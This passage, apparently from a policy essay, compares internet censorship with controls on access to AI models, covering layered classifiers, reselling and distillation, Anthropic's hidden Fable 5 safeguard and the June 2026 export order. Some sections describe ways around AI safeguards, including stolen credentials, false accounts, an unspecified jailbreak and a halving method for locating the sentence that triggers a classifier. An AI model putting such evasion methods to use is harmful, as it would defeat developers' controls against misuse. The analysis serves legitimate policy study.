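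Now suppose that some harmful requests take a parallel route with no checks at all. Let r be the share that do so, m the share of harmful requests that each check misses, and n the number of independent checks on the guarded route. The share that gets through is

r + (1 − r) × m^n

If r is 10%, 10.7% of harmful requests get through despite the three checks, and improving the checks cannot bring that total below 10%. The table assumes that all legitimate users take the guarded route.

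| Arrangement | Harmful requests that get through | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 2% |
| Three independent checks | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Three checks that make identical mistakes | 20% | 2% |
| Three independent checks, 10% of harmful requests unguarded | 10.7% | 5.9% |
| Four independent checks, 10% unguarded | 10.1% | 7.8% |
| Three independent checks, 5% unguarded | 5.8% | 5.9% |

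If a tenth of harmful requests take a route with no checks, adding a fourth check to the guarded route stops about six more harmful requests in every 1,000 and wrongly blocks about 19 more legitimate requests in every 1,000. Halving the share that takes the unguarded route would stop about 50 more harmful requests in every 1,000 without blocking any more legitimate ones. A developer can always add a check to its own service, but it may have no control over the unguarded route.

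These figures also apply only to people who try once. If every attempt had an independent 0.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but the risk from repeated attempts is one reason developers look for patterns across requests and ban accounts.

People who follow the rules often pass through the most layers. The hospital security engineer's requests in the earlier example go through the employer's gateway, then the developer's classifiers, then the model's own training. The criminal's requests skip the employer's gateway. If each layer had the error rates above, each of the engineer's legitimate requests would have a 5.9% chance of being wrongly blocked. The criminal would have a 4% chance of getting a harmful request through, five times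 the chance on the engineer's route. If every layer also had a wide safety margin like the one at Anthropic's gateway, the engineer's requests would be subject to all three margins.

### A second firewall in Henan

In August 2023, internet users in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib et al., 2025) traced the problem to a provincial firewall that checks traffic leaving Henan. A connection from Henan to a foreign site therefore has to pass the provincial firewall and then the Great Firewall.

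The team rented pairs of servers in seven Chinese cities, including Henan's capital, Zhengzhou, and others in Singapore and the United States. In each pair, one server opened connections and the other accepted them but never sent data back. The researchers stopped both from sending reset packets, so any reset that arrived must have come from a filter in between. The Henan filter's resets contain ten unusual bytes that the national firewall's lack, so the team could tell which filter had sent a reset.

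On 10 July 2024 the researchers tested the names of 10,000 popular sites. On connections from other Chinese cities to servers abroad, the national firewall blocked about 479 of them. On connections from Zhengzhou to servers abroad, the national firewall and Henan's filter together blocked 594. The researchers tested Henan's filter alone by connecting Zhengzhou to other Chinese cities, a route that never crosses the national border, and the filter blocked 122 sites on average. The two separate counts add up to about 601, so only about seven sites were on both lists. Nearly everything that Henan's filter blocked in this test was open in the rest of China.

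Longer tests showed a much bigger difference. Wu and colleagues checked 227 million domains each week between December 2023 and March 2025, with a seven-month gap. Henan's firewall blocked 4.2 million of them and the national one blocked about 741,000. The two blocked about 479,000 of the same domains, so the province blocked at least 3.7 million that the national firewall did not block in any of the tests.

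Those totals exaggerate what a user in Henan would have noticed on a given day, because the province's rules kept changing. In daily tests of a million popular sites, half of Henan's blocks lasted 21 days or less, while more than half of the national ones lasted throughout the measurements. Much of the change came from rules that covered an entire suffix. On three days in early 2024, Henan blocked all 5,334 sites ending in ".com.au" the team tested, and for most of February it blocked all 1,547 ending in ".org.uk". It also blocked the websites of American states, such as texas.gov. Wu and colleagues could not work out why Henan kept adding and removing these rules.

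One possible reason is that local officials fear blame for letting something through, as Chinese network engineers said in Radio Free Asia's *Regional Chinese censorship more aggressive than national Great Firewall*. This is plausible, since platforms that face fines overblock for the same reason, but these are the opinions of a few local people. One engineer also said that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for years. Wu and colleagues found no provincial filter in the six other cities they tested, but none of those cities is in these three regions.

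Henan's extra layer covers traffic between Henan and other provinces, which a border filter misses. But Wu and colleagues found that small changes on the user's own computer were enough to evade it, and popular circumvention tools now make those changes automatically. The extra layer therefore adds little difficulty for someone determined to read forbidden news, who still has to get past the national firewall. It does stop a shopper who has never needed a circumvention tool from opening an Australian shop's site.

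In the invented example, every check was equally accurate. If three independent layers instead wrongly block 1%, 1% and 10% of legitimate requests, the total is about 11.8%, and most of it comes from the third. A company could cause the same problem by putting its own crude filter in front of a developer's classifiers. Anthropic spent two months reducing false alarms on biology questions, but a customer's staff would notice no improvement if their employer's filter was blocking the same questions.

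### Who goes round a block

The number of blocked users who switch to another route depends partly on how much they want the blocked content. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found in an experiment with university students in Beijing that free access to blocked sites did not, on its own, lead the students to seek out politically sensitive information.

In November 2015 the researchers recruited 1,807 students at two universities. Of these, 331 already used a tool to get past the Great Firewall, so they served only as a comparison. Two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, received 18 months' free use of a fast circumvention tool that normally cost $25 a month. To encourage some of these students to read foreign news, the researchers also sent them newsletters about blocked news sites for two months, then offered them quizzes for another two. The quizzes paid $2.50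 for a correct answer, which students could find on the front page of the New York Times' Chinese edition. The tool recorded which foreign sites the students visited, as disclosed in the user agreement.

Only 55% of the students who got the tool without encouragement activated it. Among other students who had won a free video streaming account at the same time, 86% activated it within a week. The tool's active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites such as Google and YouTube, but fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

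The quizzes changed what students read, while the newsletters made little difference. Students given the quizzes kept reading the New York Times after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it. Chen and Yang conclude that fear of the government was probably not the main obstacle, and that students had underestimated how useful they would find foreign news.

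Most of the students attended one of China's top universities, so the effects might differ for other people. Chen and Yang point out that such students are unusually curious and good with technology, which might make the effects larger, but also better informed already, which might make them smaller. Information also reached students who never used the tool. If a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. In the researchers' model, this spread was too weak to inform the whole student population.

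In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2017) explains more broadly why people don't bypass the Great Firewall even when they could. She compares it to a tax, because anyone who spends the time and money can still reach a blocked site. Surveys suggested that only 3–5% of urban residents used a VPN. Those who knew they could get round the firewall but didn't mostly said they had no reason to, didn't know how, or found it too much trouble. Few said they were afraid. VPN users tended to be younger, richer and better educated.

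In the Asia Experts Forum interview *Molly Roberts on Censored*, Roberts calls China's methods "porous and incomplete". The gaps are not necessarily a failure for the censor, because a block that most people hardly notice provokes less anger than a complete one. Even among the internet users surveyed, only half knew that the firewall existed.

Sudden blocks work less well. In September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram, which many people in the mainland opened every day. Instagram use fell, but Roberts and the political scientist William Hobbs believe that the block also led to millions of VPN downloads. Many of the new VPN users then went on to Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, so blocking Instagram weakened blocks that China had put in place long before.

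A simple rule fits both sets of findings. Let v be what someone gains from the blocked service compared with the best permitted alternative, and c the cost of getting round the block in money, effort and risk. The person goes round it when

v > c

Chen and Yang brought c close to zero, yet 45% of the students who received no encouragement didn't activate the tool, so v must have been tiny for them. The Instagram block left c unchanged but affected people who used the app daily, whose v was high.

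This also means r in the earlier formula has to be the unguarded share of harmful requests, which may be much larger than the unguarded share of all requests. A criminal who expects a ransom has a high v, so the share of urban residents who used VPNs (3–5%) is a poor guide to the share of criminals who would leave a guarded AI service.

### India's week without Telegram

On 16 June 2026, India's government ordered a sudden block on Telegram until 22 June because fraudsters were using it to sell fake papers to candidates for a national medical entrance exam. More than 150 million people in India use the app.

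VPN downloads rose at once. Free Press Journal's *VPN Downloads Surge In India As Government Restricts Telegram* (2026) reports that downloads of the main VPN apps reached 208,000 on the day of the announcement, up from a recent average of 139,000, according to the app-tracking company Appfigures. TelecomLive's *Triggered by Telegram curbs, VPN downloads hit 2026 high* (2026) reports 919,000 downloads across the top 100 VPN apps on 17 June, 76% above the previous week's daily average.

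That is about 400,000 more than usual. Even if every extra download came from a different Telegram user, those users would make up only about 0.3% of the app's users in India. Some people already had a VPN, and others may have downloaded one later in the week, but most probably waited out the block or switched to another app. Downloads of the rival messenger Signal roughly quadrupled on Google Play. Those counts can't show whether the fraudsters moved too, or whether enough candidates followed them to make the scam worthwhile.

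India also used two layers, the app stores and the network. Google and Apple removed Telegram from their Indian app stores, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telegram Stops Working for Existing Users in India but Operational on VPN* (2026). New users had to get past both the store removal and the network block. Existing users already had the app, so its removal made no immediate difference to them, and a VPN got them past the network block.

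*India blocked Telegram during exams* (Xynou and Filastò, 2026) found from volunteers' measurements that internet providers again used a mixture of blocking methods. One provider, Rcom, appears to have announced false routes for Telegram's addresses, which leaked abroad and caused outages in several countries, much as Pakistan Telecom's did in 2008. The damage was limited this time because many international carriers now reject invalid routes.

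Russia's repeated blocks have had a lasting effect on people's habits, though a one-week block may not. The share of Russians who tell pollsters they use a VPN rose from 23% in 2022 to 36%, according to The News International's *Russians turn to VPNs, multiple phones as internet controls deepen* (2026). In March 2026 the five most popular VPNs had 9.2 million downloads on Google Play, 14 times as many as a year earlier. Once people have a VPN, they can use it for the next blocked site with almost no extra effort.

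### Resold access to AI models

People whom an AI developer blocks may also find another route to the same models or switch to a substitute. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China. Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese business customers through its Azure cloud, while Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese developers offered free use or discounts to customers who switched.

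A blocked user could also buy access from a reseller, who holds accounts in a permitted country and passes on other people's requests for a fee. Staff at Chinese companies did something similar within a single business when they used Claude through foreign subsidiaries. The size of the resale market is hard to establish because a successful reseller looks like an ordinary busy customer.

Resale mostly defeats identity controls because the developer checks the reseller, but nobody has to check the reseller's customers. The developer's classifiers still screen each request, so a customer who asks for an exploit should get the same refusal as anyone else. Reselling accounts with relaxed use controls, such as those of approved security firms, is more dangerous because a buyer would get past both identity and use controls. OpenAI's hardware passkeys and Anthropic's limits on user numbers make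 these accounts harder to share.

Some resellers steal the access they sell. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used its customers' exposed credentials to get into AI services, including Azure's version of OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft, the group altered what the services would do and sold access to others, with instructions for making harmful content such as sexual images of celebrities. Stricter checks on customers would not have helped, because the stolen credentials belonged to customers who had already passed whatever checks Microsoft had.

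Buyers take risks too. A reseller can read and keep every prompt, or quietly supply a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A researcher in an unsupported country who only wants help with a paper may end up showing unpublished work to a stranger. The developer also loses information, because many people's requests arrive mixed together under one account. Banning that account cuts off all of them.

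### Copying a model through its answers

A resold account is useful only until the developer closes it, but distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one) can produce a lasting substitute. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through networks of false accounts.

If Claude's 16 million answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for the initial training of its Llama 3 models. They could not have replaced that stage, but later training needs far less material. DeepSeek, one of the accused companies, reported in 2025 that it had used about 800,000 examples to pass on the reasoning skills of its R1 model to much smaller models. Sixteen million is 20 times as many, although their value to a rival would depend on what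 the accounts had asked.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July, Reuters reported in November.

The officials were right that distillation is common, as DeepSeek's work with its own model shows, and it isn't illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Anthropic also complained about false accounts, which are deceptive even if the technique is accepted.

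People also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have a stake in their own account. A good test would compare the same model trained with and without answers from American models, and only the developers could run it.

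Distillation lets a rival use outputs from a developer's guarded model to train a separate model that people can use instead. Requests to the rival's model don't pass through Anthropic's classifiers, and if the rival publishes the weights, anyone can run the model privately.

The classifiers at the original gateway still partly limit what the copy learns. If Claude refused to write an exploit, the rival has no exploit from that request to train on. But Claude answers ordinary programming questions for everyone, and a model that learns to program better from those answers will probably also get better at finding software flaws. Closing the false accounts prevents further copying, but it can't remove what the rival's model has already learned.

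## Who may order a block, and whether users are told

When Anthropic closes a fake account, the people behind it learn that the company has noticed them, and they can open another. A developer could instead leave the account open and quietly give it worse answers. Internet censors have long had the same choice between blocking users openly and quietly degrading their service.

### Open and hidden blocks

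When a block is open, users learn that someone has deliberately stopped them. The web has had a standard error code for legal blocks, 451, since 2016, and operators who use it are supposed to explain who demanded the block and under which law. A hidden block looks like a technical fault. The Great Firewall, for example, forges reset packets, which look to users much like a broken connection.

Zhang and Sastry make a related distinction between "hard" chokepoints, where the censor removes information explicitly and permanently, and "soft" ones, where the censor restricts it in ways people are less likely to notice. For example, in March 2021 Russia slowed Twitter nationwide to press the company to delete activists' posts. Social networks can also use "shadow bans", which may leave a post visible only to its author or lower its ranking. Zhang and Sastry expect soft methods to provoke milder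 reactions, and they judge that these methods take fewer resources and are more common.

A hard block can also be hidden. The Chinese app YY discarded messages that contained certain keywords without telling the sender.

Hidden blocking can make a service seem to work better. Zhang and Sastry cite a comparison of 3,160 search results in which 171 of Baidu's links led to pages that were inaccessible in China, compared with 400 of Google's. A Chinese user might have preferred Baidu for having fewer dead links, even though users can at least tell from a dead link that a page exists.

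### Why engineers want users to know

Barnes and colleagues want operators to tell users promptly about a block so that people can get mistakes corrected. Otherwise, the owner of a wrongly blocked site may spend days looking for a fault in the server. Operators also find it hard to know when to lift a block, for instance after the owner of a hacked site has cleaned it up. The owner has a strong incentive to tell them, but can only do so if they know about the block.

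Barnes and colleagues also describe a case that supports secrecy. CleanFeed, a British filter against images of child sexual abuse, sent traffic for suspicious addresses to a second machine, which checked the individual page. The security researcher Richard Clayton showed that users could detect this rerouting and use it to find the illegal sites. The operator had not announced which addresses were suspicious, so withholding notice was not enough to keep the list secret.

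### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against requests about building frontier language models, such as how to organise large training runs or design AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered these requests, but that Anthropic made the answers less effective without telling the user. By contrast, Anthropic openly rerouted requests about cybersecurity and biology.

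In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered, and making small changes to its trained parameters. Anthropic expected these methods to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

The rule was public, but only in a 319-page document about the model's safety. A user who read it would know that Anthropic weakened some answers but couldn't tell whether their own were affected.

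Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips. But the rule also protected Anthropic from competitors, so users had some reason to doubt its motives.

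After a day of protests, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It would send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, notify the user every time, and give programmers using the API a reason for the refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* had accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible filters, though they seemed oversensitive, but objected to the hidden one. The programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but wanted Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether.

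When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, it said it would continue to notify users whenever it blocked a request and sent it to Opus 4.8 instead. It also published a list of the cyber harms its classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

### What an attacker can learn from a notice

Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because people can probe a visible one, which would therefore have to be robust and take longer to build. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, raise few false alarms, and be ready sooner.

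Suppose a prompt has 64 sentences and one of them triggers the classifier. If the user gets a notice after every block, they can send half the prompt, see whether the classifier blocks it, and repeat with whichever half contains the trigger. They will find the sentence in six tests.

Without a notice, the user has to judge from the quality of the answers whether a safeguard intervened. If the model normally succeeds at 80% of similar tasks and the safeguard reduces this to 60%, the user needs about 80 attempts with each half of the prompt to tell the two rates apart fairly reliably. Six rounds of halving the prompt would take nearly 1,000 attempts.

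That would discourage most individuals, but Anthropic was mainly worried about AI developers. A company like the ones it accused of distilling Claude could easily afford 1,000 tests, and could learn what to look for from Anthropic's document. An academic who triggered the safeguard by accident would be less likely to run that many tests, and might conclude that a good idea didn't work.

Secrecy can also reduce displacement to other models. Someone who gets a refusal from Fable 5 may ask GPT-5.5 instead, while someone who gets a poor answer may never realise that they should try another model. But users whom the classifier flagged by mistake may not realise it either.

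Hidden errors are also harder to fix. Customers' frustration with the biology rerouting gave Anthropic a reason to reduce it, but few would have complained about a safeguard they couldn't detect. The 0.03% estimate doesn't show how many flagged requests were false alarms. If genuine attempts to build a competing frontier model made up 0.01% of traffic, at least two-thirds of the flagged requests would have been false alarms.

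Anthropic can tell users which rule a request triggered without identifying the sentence responsible. An attacker can still run the six tests, but an honest user who sees the notice knows not to rely on the answer and can complain.

### The legal basis of the June order

Three days after the launch, Fable 5's users faced the opposite problem. Anthropic announced that it was switching the model off, so everyone knew about the block, but the public could not read the government's order. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

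The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China and doesn't publish them. They take effect without public consultation.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

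- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A Commerce regulation allows the department to require a licence when an export might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order poorly. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

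Both grounds also require an export. The department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user didn't receive the underlying technology or source code. The House's bill on remote access also suggests that existing law didn't clearly cover such use.

Harvard Law Review predicts that the government will argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to an export. But the export rules treat a similar case differently. Giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though people can reverse-engineer the program from it with some effort.

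*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop something the rules already cover, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, thought the government had a plausible legal framework. The letter turned out to restrict the models themselves rather than particular kinds of answer, which makes that theory harder to apply.

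### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, defended the order as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. If that is right, waiting for a public consultation would have left a dangerous capability available for months.

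Anthropic disputed the danger, and its later tests with weaker models support its view. It also complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a clear and fair process.

Other critics also focused on accountability. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "least answerable instrument" the administration had. Rasser (2026) objects in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a competitor's private report led to the shutdown without independent validation or a public written record. The competitor was Amazon, which is also a major investor in Anthropic and so had something to lose.

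The government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic made the lack of published reasons more damaging. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it tried to limit military uses of Claude, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other developers. This doesn't prove retaliation, but without published reasons, outsiders couldn't judge whether officials had treated Anthropic differently because of the evidence or because of the quarrel.

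The government had a good reason not to publish the jailbreak, because others could have copied it. But the government could still have published its legal argument and explained what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted.

#### Challenging the order in court

The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules for judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to make a harder argument, for example that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

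Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a judge to vacate the order, arguing that no statute authorised it. Three days later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the exemption covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so neither the partners nor Anthropic had to sort employees by nationality.

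The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security problems and addressing them. Legion then dropped its case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The lawsuit therefore ended without a ruling on whether access to a model counts as an export, and the government could argue again that it does.

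### How the European Union can restrict a model

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and run its own tests on the model. If the tests raise serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the developer to restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw it. Before making these requests, the Commission may open a formal dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

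The Act entitles the company to written grounds and normally to a hearing before the Commission acts, although the Commission can skip the hearing in urgent cases. The company's customers don't have the same right to an explanation. The phrase "necessary and appropriate" also leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

The biggest practical difference is that the EU's power applies to a market rather than to nationalities. Anthropic's gateway already checks a user's region, so the company could withdraw a model from the EU and keep it running elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues observe that people object less to a block whose effects stay within the territory or organisation of whoever ordered it. As an example of a block that spread further, they cite the US government's seizure of domain names belonging to RojaDirecta, a Spanish website. The directory servers for those names were in the United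 States, so the addresses stopped working everywhere, including in Spain, where the site was legal.

Rasser proposes a new American agency that would combine a faster response with some of the EU's safeguards. It would review urgent claims within 72 hours and could then issue temporary orders.

| | June 2026 order | EU AI Act | Rasser's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | Officials' judgement of the risk | The Commission can test the model first | Check of the claim within 72 hours, then independent validation |
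| Reasons | Unpublished letter without details of the concern | Written grounds for the company | Written decision within 30 days, with unclassified findings |
| Who loses access | All foreigners, and in practice everyone | Users in the EU | Depends on how serious the risk is |

A 30-day limit would not have shortened the June suspension, which lasted 18 days. Matching the response to the risk would have helped more. Under Rasser's scheme, a narrow jailbreak might require only a fix and closer monitoring, so Fable 5 could have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier.

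### Using a control for something else

Once a company has built a control, governments and courts may find other uses for it. The internet provider BT developed a filter called CleanFeed to block images of child abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded an English court to order BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The court reasoned in part that BT already had the technology, so blocking another site would cost little.

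The same could happen with AI developers' controls. Anthropic introduced classifiers and fallbacks mainly to prevent serious harm, but it also uses them to enforce a ban on building competing models. Identity checks are another example. In June the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, which made the order disruptive and gave officials a reason to lift it soon. If Anthropic could verify every user's nationality, the next order could cut off only foreigners, but officials might also issue it more readily and leave it in place longer.

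Laws can limit how officials use a control by naming its permitted purposes. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control specifying which technical capabilities concern the department. Developers would then know whether a new model was covered, and officials would have to change a public rule before restricting anything else.

Transparency reports can help outsiders notice when officials start using a control more widely, as Apple's did with the app removals in Russia. An AI developer could report how many requests it blocks under each rule, how many users appeal, and how often it reverses its decision.

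Appeals can correct individual abuses, but they may take years. Zhang and Sastry describe how Turkey passed an internet law in 2007 to clean up the web and then blocked more and more sites, especially after the Gezi protests of 2013. It blocked Wikipedia in April 2017, and the Constitutional Court did not rule that this violated freedom of expression until December 2019. Rasser would instead make an order lapse if officials miss the deadline for a written decision, so a block without published reasons would end even if nobody could afford to sue.

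## Whether the lessons of censorship carry over to AI

Rasser's deadline would give AI companies a protection that the owners of blocked websites in Turkey lacked. Borrowing a lesson like this assumes that restricting a model is much like blocking a website. The same assumption supports an argument about where controls on AI belong:

1. Censors and AI developers both try to stop some people from getting something that reaches them through a chain of intermediaries.
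2. The links in the two chains correspond. For example, the developer's gateway is like a national border, and a cloud host is like an internet provider.
3. The same things make a link effective in both chains, such as how many people depend on it and how much its operator can find out.
4. AI controls therefore belong at the links where censorship has worked best.

Censors have about 30 years of experience, so AI developers could learn a lot from them if the argument held. Each step of the argument is partly right.

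### Copying a text and copying a model

A banned text has to get past the censor only once, because readers can then copy it from one another. But someone who wants help from a hosted model must use the developer's servers for every answer, so the developer can refuse any request and can change its rules overnight.

Researchers cited by Barnes and colleagues found that blocking The Pirate Bay, a site for finding pirated films and music, had no lasting net effect on the number of people who downloaded from illegal sources. They also noted that the effects of legal action against file sharing typically fade after about six months.

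Closing the company behind a program may achieve just as little. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes Grokster, whose software let people swap music. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a company could be liable for encouraging piracy as Grokster had. Grokster shut down, but the copies on people's computers kept working because they didn't need the company's servers. An open-weight model is like Grokster's program. Zittrain contrasts such programs with software that stays in contact with its author, who can adjust it after the user has it, as the developer of a hosted model can.

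Hosted models differ from texts less than they seem to, because people can also copy a model's weights and answers. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that even a restricted model can leak, and that other developers can replicate it.

A copied answer is more useful for some tasks than for others. If a model writes an exploit for a program that thousands of hospitals use, one criminal can sell it to others, and it spreads much as a banned text does. If the flaw is in software that one hospital wrote for itself, the exploit is useless elsewhere, and an attacker needs new answers for the next target. A developer therefore has the biggest advantage over a censor when users need new help for each target.

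### Who controls the server

Barnes and colleagues write that the best way to block a service is to disable it at the server. Censors often can't, because the server belongs to someone abroad who wants people to reach it, so they filter at the border or at internet providers instead. Barnes and colleagues observe that when a server's owner refuses to block something, governments may block it elsewhere in the network. Indonesia and Malaysia did this with Grok.

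Censors filter traffic at the border because they don't run the servers they want to block. An AI developer already runs the server, so looking for an AI equivalent of a border filter would mean imitating a workaround it doesn't need.

But a government that wants to restrict AI may be in the censor's position. In June the US government could stop people from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic obeyed. If a foreign developer refused, the government would have to turn to networks, app stores or cloud hosts in its own territory. Whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model controls the server, and may be the person the government wants to stop.

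Some other links correspond more closely. A school blocks a chatbot with the same filter and the same control over its laptops that it uses to block a website. A cloud host that offers Claude resembles a server, while one that only rents out machines is more like an internet provider, because it usually doesn't look at what its customers do.

Zhang and Sastry argue that even censorship no longer divides neatly into controls on the device, the network and the server. The Chinese app YY, for instance, checked messages on the user's device and reported forbidden ones to its servers. Anthropic's planned safeguards for business customers will also span more than one layer, because they divide the work between Anthropic and the customer. Pairing each layer of censorship with a single layer of AI controls describes such arrangements poorly.

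### What the operator has to recognise

Coverage matters in the same way for internet censorship and AI, because a control on either is weak if users can easily go elsewhere. In *The promise of Internet intermediary liability*, Mann and Seth Belzley argue that payment companies are especially effective enforcers because there are few of them and illicit businesses struggle to find a replacement. Peer-to-peer networks weaken a control because users exchange files directly with many others, any of whom is easy to replace. By the same reasoning, a rule for three large cloud companies should be more effective than one for hundreds of small hosts.

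Incentives also matter in both cases, for AI applications as much as for Chinese platforms that fear fines.

The biggest difference is in recognising what to block. A censor only has to identify a banned text, whatever the reader's purpose. If the Great Firewall could decrypt every page, it could block the forbidden ones and let the rest through. OpenAI can already read every prompt at its gateway, but it can't tell from the words alone whether a request to find software flaws came from a hospital's engineer or a criminal.

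Some requests to AI models are more like banned texts. A developer can refuse to make sexual images of children regardless of who asks or why, and Anthropic's ban on ransomware is similar. For these requests, better access to the content helps an AI developer as much as it would help a censor. It helps much less with dual-use work, where the danger of an answer depends on who receives it.

### How many people a control has to stop

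Even if the links corresponded perfectly, the places where censorship has worked best might not suit AI. A government can keep most of its population away from foreign news even if a determined minority uses VPNs, but a developer that wants to prevent a catastrophic attack is worried about the few people determined enough to get around its controls.

A leaky control can still reduce the danger. Suppose 100 people want to use a model to cause a disaster, and each would have an independent 1% chance of succeeding with its help. The chance that at least one succeeds is

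1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If a control turns away 90 of them, the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%

But the ten who get round the control are probably more capable than the rest. If each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 40%. The control would stop 90% of the people but reduce the risk by only a little over a third. Its value also depends on how many people are trying. If 1,000 people each had a 1% chance, turning away 900 would reduce the risk from near certainty to 63%.

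Other harms grow roughly in proportion to the number of users. If a control stops 90% of people from making sexualised images of their classmates, it probably prevents most of the harm, even if some people find another app. A school that wants pupils to write their own essays can also tolerate a few who evade the filter.

Internet censorship is a better guide to controlling nudify apps and classroom chatbots than to preventing a biological attack. For the rarer and more serious harms, policymakers need other grounds for choosing who enforces the controls.

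### Kraakman's test for gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they didn't commit but might have prevented. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain sets out the four conditions under which Kraakman thought this kind of liability made sense:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter the wrongdoer.
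- The gatekeeper has too little private incentive to prevent it.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers.
- Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

The first condition probably holds in the example of the hospital and the criminal, because an extortion gang in a country that won't extradite its members has little to fear from American law. OpenAI's private incentives are harder to judge. It already pays for classifiers, and an attack carried out with its model would damage its reputation. Mann thought liability would do little more to reduce hacking and viruses, because companies were already fighting them for commercial reasons.

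Reliability is the biggest difficulty. OpenAI may refuse the criminal's request, but the criminal can try an open-weight model. If that model is much worse at finding flaws, OpenAI's refusal still prevents some attacks. If it is nearly as good, the refusal mainly affects people like the engineer. Some things are also harder to detect than others. A classifier can easily check whether a prompt asks for an exploit, but finding out whether the sender has permission to test the target may require a person to read a contract.

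#### Bouncers, chaperones and whistleblowers

Kraakman distinguished three roles for a gatekeeper. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, a chaperone has a long relationship with clients and watches what they do, and a whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities.

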